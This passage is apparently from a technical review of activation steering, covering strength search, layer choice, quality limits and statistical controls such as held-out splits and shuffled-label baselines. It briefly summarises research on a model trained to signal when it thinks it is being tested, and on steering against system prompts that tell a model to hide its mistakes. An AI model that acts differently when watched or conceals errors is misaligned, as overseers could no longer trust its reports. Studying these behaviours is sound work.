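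Taimeskhanov and colleagues conclude that steering necessarily makes the model worse overall, but this follows only for data that the model fits perfectly. Real models don't fit their data perfectly, so a small push in some direction could lower the loss slightly. A higher average loss also doesn't rule out gains on a particular task, such as the better maths scores that Kirtane and Huang obtained with language vectors.

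The simplified model can't describe very large strengths because its logits grow without limit, which normalisation prevents in a real transformer. The later attention and MLP parts receive normalised inputs, so the sum of their outputs, R(α), stays within fixed bounds however large α becomes. In h + αv + R(α), the term αv eventually becomes much larger than the other two. After the final normalisation, only the direction of v is left, or the opposite direction if α is negative.

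At that point the logits are the ones the model would compute from v alone, so every prompt gives the same next-token probabilities. Cross-entropy levels off because stronger steering can't change the output any further. Several tokens may share the probability, whereas in the simplified model it all goes to the tokens with the highest M.

### Tests on eleven models

Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested these predictions on eleven models, from a one-layer network with 9 million parameters to Qwen3 8B. They steered towards 12 concepts, including joy, evil, lying, maths and medicine. For most vectors, the positive examples were 500 texts about the concept, written by a Gemma model, and the negative examples were 500 texts that the model to be steered generated from an empty prompt. They averaged the activations over each text's tokens and added the vector at every position in the prompt.

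For individual tokens, the predicted pattern appeared clearly in the middle and late layers. The researchers plotted the eight tokens that were most likely at α = 200. This choice favours tokens whose probability keeps rising, yet most of the eight peaked at a lower strength and then declined. Many were related to the concept, such as "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter" for joy. The theory was less successful at identifying which tokens would dominate at high strength. These tokens had the most extreme values of M when the researchers steered the last layer, but generally not when they steered earlier ones.

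Cross-entropy, measured on a million tokens of web text, also matched the theory. It was lowest around α = 0, rose as steering grew stronger in either direction, and levelled off at large strengths. Steering also lowered scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test.

The S-shaped curve for the concept was less reliable, and the paper's appendix calls this prediction only partially verified. For each strength, the researchers sampled 32 continuations of each of 12 prompts and asked a judge model whether the concept was present. Several things disturbed the curves:

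- Steering in early layers gave erratic results, and the tokens it favoured were often unrelated to the concept.
- Llama 2 was less consistent than the other models, and lying gave less regular curves than joy.
- At some strengths, the most likely token was a full stop or a dash, so the text degenerated before the concept took over.
- For evil in Gemma 3 1B, the curve rose, dipped and rose again. The early rise came from words such as "cold" and "sad", which the judge had counted as evil. A stricter judging prompt, with examples of what not to count, removed most of it.

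Under the original judging prompt, any word linked to the concept counted, even in a nonsensical sentence, so a high score on these curves doesn't mean the text was usable. Sampling can also hide the start of the rise, because a word whose probability goes from 0.0001 to 0.001 will still rarely appear in 384 short texts.

The token pattern held under several changes to the method, including steering only the last token, scaling v to length 1 and using just ten examples per class. The position of each peak depends on the prompt as well as the token, both in the theory and in the formula for the angle. A strength that suits one prompt may therefore be too weak or too strong for another.

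### Logistic curves in a probe's reading

Gupta and Shenk also found S-shaped curves, but in the output of a probe instead of the text. They studied time horizon, or how far ahead a situation extends. The horizon was explicit in some prompts, such as "The household should allocate funds to emergency savings" followed by "this afternoon" or "in five years". In others it was only implied, through activities such as covering a utility bill or developing an estate plan. Gupta and Shenk trained a probe at each layer to distinguish short horizons from long ones.

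They then steered short-horizon activations towards the long horizon, increasing the coefficient from 0 to 1 in ten steps. At each step, they let the model finish its computation and applied the probe for the last layer. They did this separately for every layer of the seven models and for both kinds of prompt, and fitted a logistic curve to each of the 468 sets of results. The median R² was 0.99999, where 1 means the curve passes through every point.

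| Median over models and layers | Stated horizon | Implied horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "long" without steering | 0.017 | 0.057 |
| Coefficient at which it reaches 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.47 |
| Steepness of the curve | 13.4 | 6.8 |
| Probability of "long" at full strength | 1.00 | 0.97 |

With a steepness of 13.4, the probability goes from 10% to 90% over a third of the coefficient's range, and with 6.8 it takes about two-thirds. The exception was Gemma 2 2B on implied horizons, where the probe already gave "long" a probability of 0.93 before any steering, so there was no threshold to measure.

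Gupta and Shenk conclude that the logistic curve correctly describes the response. However, a linear probe computes a weighted sum and passes it through a logistic function to get a probability. If steering changes the weighted sum in proportion to the coefficient, the output will follow a logistic curve. The close fit suggests that steering's effect at the last layer is almost proportional to the coefficient. It doesn't show that the model switches from one horizon to the other, and the researchers didn't test whether steering changed what the models wrote.

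A control experiment shows why the probe must be applied at a layer after the steered one. Adding αv at the steered layer automatically raises the weighted sum of a probe with weights w by α(w·v), just as it raises the projection onto v, regardless of what the later layers do.

Gupta and Shenk compared two routes from short to long horizons, a straight line and a curve through the average activations for ten time spans between one day and 500 years. With this immediate reading, taken before the later layers run, the two results differed by about 10⁻⁷, which is rounding error. When the model finished its computation first, the routes still gave nearly the same result in most cases, but they differed clearly for implied horizons in Gemma 2 2B, a difference the immediate reading could not have detected.

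The same problem arises when interpreting the effect of depth. For stated horizons, the median steepness rose from 10.7 in the first quarter of the layers to 34.1 in the last, and Gupta and Shenk describe the deep layers as almost an on-off switch. But a push near the end of the model passes through few layers before it reaches the probe, so the steepest curves come from the tests closest to the immediate reading, where the result follows from the probe's own weights.

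## Choosing the layer and strength

There is usually a range of strengths that is high enough to have an effect but low enough to avoid producing nonsense. Researchers can't predict this range from theory for a particular vector, layer and model, so they have to find it by generating text with many combinations of layer, steered tokens and strength, then scoring the results.

### A search procedure

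1. List the candidate layers and token positions. Middle layers often work best, so it makes sense to try every second or third layer there and only a few near the start and end.
2. Express each strength as a percentage of the typical activation length at that layer. Four or five values between 5% and 40% are a reasonable start for a vector added at one layer.
3. Find out where the output breaks down, using a few dozen prompts. Repeated words, empty replies and text that ignores the prompt are easy to spot, and stronger settings at that layer need no further testing.
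4. Run the remaining settings on validation prompts, along with a strength of zero, and score every reply for the property and for quality.
5. Among the settings that stay within a quality limit, choose the one with the largest effect. Set the limit before looking at the scores.
6. Search more finely around that setting, then fix it and measure the final result on test data, because the best of many settings looks better than it is.

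Testing ten layers, four strengths and two choices of tokens means 80 settings, and with 100 prompts for each, 8,000 replies to generate and judge. Herbster and colleagues tried all 80 layers of Llama 3.3 70B with five strengths, or 400 settings for ordinary steering alone. They suggest some ways to reduce this work. The middle layers worked best for both honesty and compassion, the same range of strengths worked for both, and the differences between layers were large enough to show up with few prompts. But the best layers differed between Llama and Qwen, so a new model needs its own search.

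### Why layer and strength need a joint search

Developers often test an AI assistant by having a second model play the user. These simulated users tend to be too polite, thorough and cooperative. Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector*, tried to correct this with a class-mean vector. They had a model reflect on each of several hundred conversations, once as the user and once as the assistant, and averaged the differences in activations.

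They then steered Qwen 3.5 9B while it wrote requests for 100 tasks, such as assembling furniture. A judge model rated each request from 1 to 5 on how much it resembled a real user's, which meant being short, informal and sparing with details. Its ratings correlated at 0.80 with human ratings. They tried 31 layers and strengths of 10%, 20% and 30% of each token's activation length.

Without steering, the average score was 1.51. Steering at layers 11 to 13 raised it by about 2 points, and increasing the strength from 20% to 30% at those layers added around half a point. From layer 16 on, 30% was often no better than 10%, and from layer 19 on it was sometimes worse. A researcher who settled on layer 20 and varied only the strength would have concluded that the vector hardly works.

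A narrower search went up to 40%. In each table cell, the first number is the judge's score, and the second is the share of the message's words that repeat the task description in the same order.

| Layer | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.78 / 0.27 | 2.22 / 0.38 | 3.00 / 0.54 | 3.55 / 0.65 |
| 11 | 1.92 / 0.30 | 2.80 / 0.49 | 3.39 / 0.63 | 3.65 / 0.71 |
| 12 | 1.95 / 0.32 | 3.13 / 0.55 | 3.56 / 0.63 | 3.88 / 0.71 |
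| 13 | 1.96 / 0.30 | 3.05 / 0.51 | 3.55 / 0.58 | 3.83 / 0.62 |
| 14 | 1.68 / 0.24 | 2.10 / 0.29 | 2.70 / 0.37 | 3.42 / 0.47 |

Jeong and colleagues used strengths of at most 30%. Based on the judge's score alone, the best choice would be layer 12 at 40%, but at that strength the messages were extremely short and mostly copied the task description.

The table also shows that varying only the layer or only the strength can miss a good combination. Layer 14 has the lowest score of the five layers at 30%, but at 40% it scores slightly higher than layer 11 does at 30%, with much less copying. If the quality limit allowed at most half of the words to be copied, layer 14 at 40% would be the best choice. It may not be the best overall, because copying is only one kind of damage. Comparing layers only at 30%, or strengths only at layer 11, would not have found this setting.

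Settings don't carry over to other models either. Llama 3.1 8B responded most to steering in layers 1 to 10, while Granite 3.3 8B, an IBM model, responded most near layer 12 and at layers 19 to 23. When Granite was steered at layer 11, none of its outputs had repeated-token errors at a relative strength of 20%, but 13% did at 30% and 91% did at 40%. Relative strengths make the size of a push comparable between models, but pushes of the same relative size can have different effects.

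When the aim is to match a known level of a behaviour, the researcher should choose the setting that comes closest to it, which may not be the one with the largest effect. Jeong and colleagues also had the steered Qwen model play a struggling maths student. Real students expressed doubt in 33.7% of their messages, compared with 39.4% for the model without steering and 57.2% at a strength of 30%. For misunderstandings, the figures were 21.5% for real students, 3.6% without steering and 18.9% at 30%. Steering at 30% brought the model closer to real students on misunderstandings but further from them on doubt, so no single strength suits both behaviours.

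### Setting the quality limit

Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, trained a model to print the sign § whenever it treats a prompt as a test, then tried to make the sign more or less frequent by steering. They added each vector at six layers at once and tried eleven such groups of layers, with strengths of 4%, 8% and 12% of the median activation length per layer. Among the settings that kept accuracy on a set of general-knowledge questions within 5 percentage points of the unsteered model's, they chose the one that changed the sign's frequency the most.

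Donnelly and colleagues then ran a finer search. Without steering, the sign appeared in 98.1% of answers to these questions. Steering at layers 20 to 40 lowered this to 46.6% at a strength of 12%, 40.0% at 13% and 29.6% at 14%, while accuracy fell by 0.2, 4.0 and 7.4 points. The rule would allow 13%, but they used 12%, accepting a slightly weaker effect to keep almost all of the accuracy.

A limit like this needs to be tested on enough questions. The first search used 200 and selected 8% for these layers, so 12% had apparently failed the accuracy limit. Yet in a repeat test with 500 questions, 12% lowered accuracy by only 0.2 points. With 200 questions and an accuracy near 75%, the standard error is about 3 points, so chance alone can make a good setting fail a 5-point limit or a bad one pass.

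The limit also has to measure the kind of quality the model's task requires. Herbster and colleagues chose the setting with the highest honesty or compassion score among those that kept coherence at or above 90% of the model's normal level. Their judge rated coherence by fluency, grammar, structure and relevance. Ordinary steering met this limit at the chosen settings but still lowered the model's scores on three benchmarks of knowledge and helpfulness. If the steered model has to answer factual questions, the limit should include accuracy on them.

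Researchers can also run the steered text through the unsteered model and measure its cross-entropy, which is higher when that model gives the text a lower probability. This takes less compute because it needs no judge. In Herbster and colleagues' tests, cross-entropy was usually lowest near the strength that the judge's scores had selected. It can't replace the other measures, since a fluent reply that shows no effect of the steering also has low cross-entropy.

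### Which tokens to steer

A vector can be added at the prompt's tokens, the reply's tokens or both. Herbster and colleagues compared steering both with steering only the reply. The steering had to counteract system prompts that told the model to hide a mistake it had made or to be dismissive towards a distressed user.

| Tokens steered | Honesty | Coherence | Compassion | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
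| None | 24 | 94 | 25 | 88 |
| Reply only | 38 | 91 | 62 | 93 |
| Prompt and reply | 75 | 89 | 78 | 87 |

All scores are out of 100. Steering only the reply leaves the activations of the harmful instruction unchanged, and the model can still attend to them when generating each new token. This is probably why honesty improved so little. The gap might be smaller if the prompt didn't push the model in the opposite direction from the vector.

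Steering the prompt alone can also be enough. In *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) add a vector to only a few prompt tokens. The model stores information from these tokens and attends to it while writing, so the vector still affects the reply. They argue that steering every generated token interferes with the model more than necessary, and their prompt-only vectors outperformed full-sequence ones on AxBench. But they trained these vectors on example replies, so the result may not hold for class-mean vectors.

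Bao and colleagues also want to avoid searching for a strength, which can take hundreds of steered replies for every new vector. They train α together with the direction. The training has its own settings, such as learning rates, but a researcher needs to tune those only once for a given layer and model. Computing a class-mean vector involves no training that could learn α, so a researcher has to repeat the search for each choice of tokens.

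### How often steering succeeds

Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, measured how outcomes vary with steering strength in an unusually large experiment. They steered Qwen3 1.7B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B towards 150 concepts, using the same 50 prompts for each. They computed the vectors from 50 positive and 50 negative examples, either as class-mean directions or as the weights of a linear probe. They tested 45 strengths for the class-mean vectors and 18 for the probe vectors, generating 1.42 million replies in total.

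A judge model sorted the replies into three groups. Understeered replies answer the prompt but lack the concept, successful replies answer the prompt and include the concept, and oversteered replies no longer answer the prompt sensibly. On a sample of 600, the judge's labels agreed well with human annotators' labels (a Cohen's kappa of 0.83, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Fan and colleagues left out pairs of prompt and concept where the unsteered reply was already successful.

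In all three models, understeering became steadily rarer and oversteering steadily more common as α increased, so success rose to a peak and then fell. The position and width of the peak differed greatly between concepts. Some concepts went from understeered to oversteered within a small range of α, while others could be steered successfully over a wide range. The peak also varied between prompts, but less.

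The table gives the percentage of successful replies for the class-mean vectors.

| Model | All concepts | Surface form | Manner of answering | Persona, topic or framing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 18.7 | 10.3 | 24.1 | 23.1 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 22.2 | 12.2 | 29.7 | 27.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 16.1 | 9.2 | 20.6 | 19.5 |

The probe vectors had overall success rates of 10.7%, 23.2% and 18.4%. These low figures are averages over all the strengths tested, including those that were far too weak or too strong. A concept that succeeds every time at 10 of the 45 strengths, and never at the others, has a success rate of 22%. The overall rates don't measure how well steering works at a carefully chosen strength. But the success rate averaged over concepts was also low at every strength, which is good evidence against using one α for all concepts.

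Fan and colleagues infer from the second column that steering vectors capture surface features, such as emojis or capital letters, less well than more abstract ones. The choice of concepts may explain part of the gap, because the surface group includes requirements such as exactly three bullet points or exactly four sentences. These require counting, and adding a constant vector is poorly suited to that.

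The useful values of α also depended on the method and the model. In Qwen and Gemma, probe vectors needed an α about 20 times as large as class-mean vectors did. In Llama, probe vectors needed less than a twentieth of the α they needed in the other two models. Different vector and activation lengths could account for much of this variation.

### Predicting the outcome from the first few tokens

Generating and judging full replies takes most of the compute in a search, so Fan and colleagues trained a predictor that needs only the first six tokens of a reply. The steered model generates these tokens, and the unsteered model then processes them. Because the text is identical, any difference between the two sets of activations comes from the steering.

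The predictor receives α, the length of v, and measurements of this difference at several tokens and layers, such as its length and how closely its direction matches that of v. It consists of many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the ones before it, and outputs a probability for each of the three outcomes.

Fan and colleagues measure its performance with the macro-F1 score. For each outcome, precision is the share of the predictor's calls that are right, and recall is the share of actual cases that it finds. The F1 score combines them:

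F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro-F1 is the plain average of the three F1 scores, so a rare outcome counts as much as a common one. If 60% of replies were oversteered, a predictor that always predicted "oversteered" would be right 60% of the time, but its macro-F1 would be 0.25.

For class-mean vectors, the predictor scored about 0.80 on new prompts with concepts it had seen in training. On 30 new concepts, it scored 0.70 for Qwen, 0.69 for Gemma and 0.72 for Llama. A version that used only α and the vector's length scored 0.52 to 0.64 on the new concepts, so the activations add information. The predictor detected oversteering most reliably, with a recall of 87 to 93%, but misclassified 20 to 37% of the successes as understeering. It is therefore better at ruling out excessive strengths than at finding the point where the concept first appears.

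To speed up the search, Fan and colleagues ranked the strengths for each prompt by their predicted chance of success. They then generated full replies in that order until the judge accepted one or they reached 20 attempts. This found a successful reply about 98% as often as trying every strength, with about 11% as many tokens. A simpler method, which starts at the weakest strength and stops at the first success, also saves many tokens, but ranking by predicted success used about 40% as many as that method.

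This search selects a strength for each prompt and needs only one success in 20 attempts. Someone who needs one fixed strength for prompts that no judge will check can expect a lower success rate. Producing the predictor's training data for one model and one type of vector took about a day and a half on 15 GPUs, so building the predictor is worthwhile only for someone who plans to test many vectors on the same model.

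### Fixed and adaptive strengths

Ordinary steering pushes every token equally, including those that already show the property. Herbster and colleagues compared this fixed push with two rules that adapt to each activation. Both use ρ, the activation's projection onto the steering direction u (scaled to length 1), and a threshold m, which a classifier learned from honest and dishonest replies. If ρ is above m, the rules change nothing. Below it, they replace h as follows:

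target rule: h + (s − ρ)u

mirror rule: h + 2α(m − ρ)u

The target rule sets the projection to a fixed value s, the average for honest replies plus α standard deviations. With α = 1, the mirror rule reflects the projection to the other side of the threshold, so activations far below the threshold move the most.

Suppose the threshold is 0 and the averages for honest and dishonest replies are 4 and −4. A fixed push with α = 1 adds 8, the difference between the averages.

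| Projection before | Fixed push, α = 1 | Target rule, α = 0 | Mirror rule, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −6 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| −1 | 7 | 4 | 1 |
| 5 | 13 | 5 | 5 |

The fixed push moves the last activation, which was already on the honest side, to 13, far beyond the honest average.

For Llama 3.3 70B under the harmful system prompts, the best settings gave these scores:

| Rule | Honesty | Coherence | Compassion | Coherence |
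|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed push | 75 | 89 | 78 | 87 |
| Target rule | 77 | 87 | 75 | 91 |
| Mirror rule | 62 | 89 | 71 | 95 |
| No steering, good system prompt | 93 | 95 | 81 | 94 |

The fixed push changed the behaviour about as much as the target rule and more than the mirror rule, but it reduced benchmark scores the most and led to the most repetition in long conversations. In the compassion test, its coherence declined over ten turns. Its results also got worse quickly when the layer or strength changed slightly. The adaptive rules worked over a wider range, so an imperfect search for the layer and strength does less harm with them.

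Some of the mirror rule's advantage may come from weaker steering, since its honesty score was 13 points lower. Comparing the rules at equal honesty would show whether it does. With the target rule, steering Llama toward honesty also reduced the model's benchmark scores. Activations for ordinary text were often near or below the threshold, so the rule pushed them even though the text had nothing to do with lying. Checking where neutral text falls relative to such a threshold would help catch this problem.

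The adaptive rules still require choosing a strength. For honesty, the target rule worked best at α = 36, which puts the target 36 standard deviations beyond the honest average. This is less extreme than it sounds, because the standard deviation is for averages over whole replies, which vary less than single tokens. Still, the rule does much more than restore a normal honest activation.

### Whether the usable range narrows in larger models

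*Steering Might Stop Working Soon*, a 2026 forum post, argues that the range of usable steering strengths may be narrower in larger models. The test was to steer Gemma 3 models of different sizes into giving a wrong answer when asked what type of bird a caracara is (it is a falcon). The steering vector was the activation for "owl" minus the activation for "hawk" in a single sentence about the bird. The usable range ran from the strength at which replies began to mention owls to the strength at which the model failed at simple programming tasks. This range was narrower in larger models, and the largest models became incoherent before they gave the wrong answer. Two other questions, on geography and planets, showed the same trend in the three smallest models.

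This is weak evidence for a general rule because it comes from three factual questions and one model family. The quality check used only five programming tasks, so a single failure changes the score by 20 percentage points. Vectors from single pairs also tend to be unreliable. The author suspects that larger models store facts more redundantly. That would make a false answer unusually hard to produce, but it would be little evidence about steering tone or honesty. One reader recommended steering at more layers, and reported no clear limit up to 12 billion parameters with a different method that works through the model's weights.

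Other results don't show a simple decline with size. In Fan and colleagues' tests, the 2-billion-parameter model had the highest success rate with both kinds of vector. The 3-billion model had the lowest rate with class-mean vectors, and the 1.7-billion model had the lowest with probe vectors. These models come from different companies and differ in more than size. Herbster and colleagues raised honesty from 24 to 75 in a model with 70 billion parameters while keeping coherence at 89, so a large model can have a usable range. They didn't compare it with smaller Llama models, so its usable range could still be narrower. Measuring the trend would take a full search of layers and strengths at every size within one model family, for many properties besides false facts.

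## Keeping test data separate

A steering vector usually looks better on the data used to make it than on new data. The direction can fit chance differences between the training examples, and the search for a layer and strength can fit chance differences between scores. Both happen even when the vector is useless, and it is fairly easy to calculate how good a useless vector can look.

### When the direction fits noise

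Suppose a researcher draws 100 positive and 100 negative activations from the same distribution, so the labels mean nothing. Each activation has 4,096 independent coordinates with mean 0 and variance 1. The true class means are equal, so the computed class-mean direction v is nothing but sampling error. By the earlier error formula, each class contributes its total variance divided by its number of examples, so the expected squared length of v is

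2 × 4,096 / 100 ≈ 82

and its length is about 9. This is also the gap between the two training classes along v. Their means differ by v, and projecting v onto its own direction gives its length. Within each class, the projections have a standard deviation of almost exactly 1. The training classes therefore lie about 9 standard deviations apart, and a threshold halfway between them classifies all 200 examples correctly.

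New examples had no influence on v, so v is an arbitrary direction for them. Both classes have an average projection of 0, so the expected gap between them is 0 and the same threshold classifies new examples correctly half the time.

The false gap between classes is smaller in real activations because their coordinates vary together. It is roughly √(2k/n) standard deviations, where n is the number of examples per class and k is the effective number of independent directions, (tr Σ)²/tr(Σ²). If k is 50 and each class has 100 examples, the gap is one standard deviation, so a random positive training example would score above a random negative one 76% of the time. This probability is the AUROC, which is 0.5 at chance.

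The noise matters little when the real difference is large. Varshney (2026), in *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence*, compared harmful and harmless requests in a small Qwen model, with 256 examples per class and 1,536 coordinates. Noise alone would give v a length of about 3.5 times the typical standard deviation of a coordinate, but the measured lengths were 33 to 61 times, depending on the layer.

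A researcher can check for noise by computing v separately from each half of the training data. Varshney gives the expected cosine similarity between the two results:

1 / (1 + 4/κ), with κ = nρ²/d

Here d is the number of coordinates and ρ is the true length of v, measured in standard deviations of a coordinate. For pure noise, ρ and the similarity are both zero. At the layer with the largest difference, the similarity was 0.994. In the earlier example with 1,600 coordinates, a true length of 10 and 100 examples per class, the similarity would be 0.61. A high similarity rules out noise but not a confound, since a confound would be present in both halves.

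In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) ran into this problem while studying a subtler property, whether a model gives in when challenged. They asked a Qwen and a Llama model trivia questions, then objected to the answers, for example with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The models replaced a correct answer with a wrong one in over 40% of cases. They computed a class-mean direction from cases where a model gave in and cases where it held firm, using the last token before its second answer.

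In a pilot with 52 cases from 13 questions, this direction had an AUROC of 0.81 on its own training data but 0.53 on questions left out of the computation. As the data grew to 355 cases, the training AUROC fell from 0.79 to 0.62, as one would expect if much of the separation was noise. With all the data, the best layer reached 0.58 for Qwen and 0.55 for Llama on left-out questions. Both were well below the 0.70 minimum the researchers had set in advance, so they didn't try to steer. The same procedure perfectly distinguished prompts with an objection from prompts without one, so it can find a direction, though that contrast is much easier.

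Measuring the effect of removing a direction on the same data used to compute it can be just as misleading. Liu (2026) found in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* that removing three directions cut a classifier's accuracy from 51.4% to 25.8% on the data used to compute them, but by only 0.2 points when the directions came from separate data.

### When the search fits noise

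Now suppose the vector is fixed and has no effect at all. The researcher tries 32 layers, five strengths and two choices of tokens, which makes 320 settings. Each measured score is the true score plus an error. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the probability that all of them stay below t standard errors is

Φ(t)³²⁰

where Φ(t) is the probability that a single error does. This equals one half at t = 2.85, and the expected value of the largest error is slightly higher, at about 2.9 standard errors. For a single setting chosen in advance, an error of that size has a probability of about 1 in 540.

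If every setting has a true success rate of 50% and is tested on 100 prompts, the standard error is 5 percentage points, and the best setting would appear to succeed about 64% of the time. Searching fewer settings reduces this inflation slowly. It is still 2.4 standard errors with 80 settings and 1.5 with ten.

In practice, neighbouring layers and strengths produce similar replies to the same prompts, so their errors are correlated. If every pair of errors has correlation c, each error is the sum of a part shared by all settings and a separate part. The shared part averages zero and shifts every score equally, so it doesn't affect which setting scores highest. Only the separate parts inflate the highest score, and their standard deviation is √(1 − c) standard errors. With c = 0.8, the inflation falls from 2.9 to 1.3 standard errors.

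*Valuing Winners* (2026), a study of randomised experiments, found in simulations that the inflation was largest with small samples, noisy measurements and nearly tied options. It was small when one option was clearly best. Choosing an option on one part of the data and measuring it on another brought the bias close to zero, but left a smaller sample for each step.

*Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026) compared choosing a layer on test data with choosing it on validation data, in models of brain recordings. Using validation data lowered the best score by 0.034 on average and by up to 0.191. In 9 of 36 comparisons, an intermediate layer had seemed better than the model's output only because it was chosen on test data. Selecting on test data can inflate results more when there are more candidates. In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, the single neurons that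 best separated a concept from other text did so by about 6 standard deviations on the data used to select them, and by about 2 on new data.

Skipping the search for a layer and strength is a poor solution, because an arbitrary setting can hide a real effect. In the same study, the researchers first steered five sizes of Qwen3 at a hand-picked layer and strength, and between 25% and 88% of the concepts passed their tests, with no clear pattern across sizes. When they chose the setting on some concepts and scored it on others, 71% to 100% passed, though this test also covered more concepts.

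### Training, validation and test data

The solution is to use different examples for each step. The researcher computes the direction on training data, along with any averages, scales or confound directions it depends on. They then use validation data to choose the layer, tokens and strength, and measure the final choice once on test data. The winning setting's validation score is still inflated, but its test score isn't, even if the validation data led to a poor choice.

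Cui and Chen (2025), in *Painless Activation Steering*, split each dataset 3:1:1 into training, validation and test questions. They build a vector from the training questions the model gets wrong, search over layers and strengths on the validation questions, and report accuracy on the test questions. A validation set can be small if the differences between settings are large. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) uses 30 artificial examples, separate from both of its test benchmarks, to choose its settings.

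Splitting individual examples at random is often not enough, because if one version of a question is in the training data and a paraphrase is in the test data, the test partly measures memory of the question. The researcher should split the data by whatever generated the examples, so that all paraphrases, answer orders and repeated samples of a question stay on the same side of the split.

Leakage between training and test data can change measured accuracy substantially, in either direction. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026) describes a probe that received the difference between two replies and predicted which one people preferred. Each pair appeared twice, once in each order, so splitting by example put reversed copies of training examples in the test data. Accuracy was 84.5% with that split and about 60% with a split by pair. Leakage lowered accuracy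 in *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026), where the two members of each pair had nearly identical text but opposite labels. When a split put one member in the training data and the other in the test data, the probe tended to copy the wrong label, and its accuracy was 24%. Keeping the pairs together raised it to 56%.

The groups sometimes have to be larger than pairs. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) puts all questions about the same person on one side of the split, because they share names and facts. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) does the same with all sentences that share a template and content, such as one profession in one sentence frame. The right grouping depends on the claim. Keeping each question on one side of the split is enough to show that a sycophancy vector works on new questions about tax, but showing that it works on new topics requires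 test topics that appear in neither the training nor the validation data.

Even a perfect split can't reveal a confound that is present in all the data. Detecting one requires test data in which the misleading correlation is absent or reversed, as in the CARE experiments on grammatical number.

### Cross-validation for small datasets

With only 60 questions, a three-way split leaves too few for each step. Nested cross-validation uses every question for testing without letting it influence its own test:

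1. Divide the questions into five groups of 12 and set one group aside.
2. Use the other 48 to choose the layer and strength, by repeatedly computing the direction on some of them and scoring it on the rest.
3. Recompute the direction on all 48 at the chosen setting and test it on the 12 questions set aside.
4. Repeat this for the other four groups and average the five results.

Each group may lead to a different vector and setting, so the average measures how well the whole procedure works. If the chosen layers differ widely between groups, the search is probably fitting noise. To get a vector for actual use, the researcher reruns the search on all 60 questions.

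Ordinary cross-validation is enough when a separate test set already exists. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) chooses the layer for its probes by cross-validation within the training data, keeping each pair in the same fold, and doesn't use the evaluation sets until the choice is final.

### Decisions to make before the test

Researchers also need to choose the vector's sign before they see the test results. A useless vector is equally likely to score slightly above or below the unsteered model, so choosing whether to add or subtract it after seeing the results makes it look 0.8 standard errors better on average.

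The same applies to the decision to stop collecting data. Suppose a researcher tests after every 50 prompts and stops as soon as the p-value (the probability of a result at least this strong if there is no effect) is below 0.05. With up to five tests, a useless vector passes about 14% of the time instead of 5%. The plan should therefore specify the number of prompts, or a stopping rule that allows for repeated testing. It should also specify the measure of success and the rules for excluding replies.

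*Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026), which studies sign errors in mathematics, shows how to document an analysis plan. For each model, the researchers saved a file listing the data split, the layers, the method for computing the direction, and six predictions, each with a numerical pass mark. They committed the file to version control, which records changes, before computing any results on held-out data.

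### Random and shuffled-label vectors

Adding a large enough vector in almost any direction changes a model's output. A researcher can use a random vector to measure how much of the steering effect would come from any vector of the same size. The researcher draws each coordinate from a normal distribution, scales the result to the length of the steering vector, and adds it at the same layer and tokens with the same strength.

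Random vectors can be too weak a control, because activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and a random vector mostly misses the directions where they vary most. For a stricter control, the researcher shuffles the labels of the training examples and recomputes the class-mean direction. This uses the same activations and procedure, but the labels carry no information. The new vector also needs rescaling, because shuffling usually makes it short, and a short vector would have little effect whatever its direction.

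For paired data, shuffling should swap the two labels in exactly half of the pairs, chosen at random. If 60 of 100 pairs keep their labels and 40 swap, the shuffled vector still contains a fifth of v, and rescaling enlarges this remainder. *SteerCheck* (2026) uses balanced sign flips, with eight positive and eight negative signs in every block of 16. It also requires a steering vector to beat two kinds of random vector, one drawn from all directions and the other only from those in which activations vary most.

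The number of control vectors limits what a comparison can show. If B control vectors are tested and m of them do at least as well as the real one, a standard estimate of the p-value is

p = (1 + m) / (1 + B)

With ten control vectors, p can't fall below 1/11, or about 0.09, even if the real vector outperforms all of them. Reaching 0.05 takes at least 19 control vectors. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) shuffled the labels 200 times. None of the directions computed from shuffled labels matched the real one, so p was 1/201, or about 0.005.

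If the real score is the best of several settings, each score from shuffled labels must be too. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* therefore repeats its scan of 29 layers after every shuffle. For probes in four models, *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.64 from a single shuffle, but a 95th percentile of 0.72 to 0.74 from 1,000 shuffles with a new layer search in each. In simulations without any real effect, *Beyond Participant-Level Cross-Validation* (2026) found false positives in 24% of cases when it picked the best of eight models before shuffling the labels, and in 4% when it repeated the choice in every shuffle.

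This may explain the weak signal that Aamir and Bin Adil found in Qwen. Its AUROC of 0.582 was just above their threshold of 0.574 from shuffled labels. But 0.582 was the best score across 28 layers, while the shuffled scores averaged 0.504, which suggests that they were not selected in the same way.

Repeating a search over generated text for every control vector would take a lot of compute. A researcher who chooses the setting on separate validation data can avoid this by testing the real and control vectors on the test data at that one fixed setting.

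### Intervals over prompts

The uncertainty of a result depends mainly on the number of prompts. Suppose a researcher samples 20 replies to each of 50 prompts, and the scores of two replies to the same prompt have a correlation of 0.5. Treating the 1,000 replies as independent understates the standard error by a factor of more than three.

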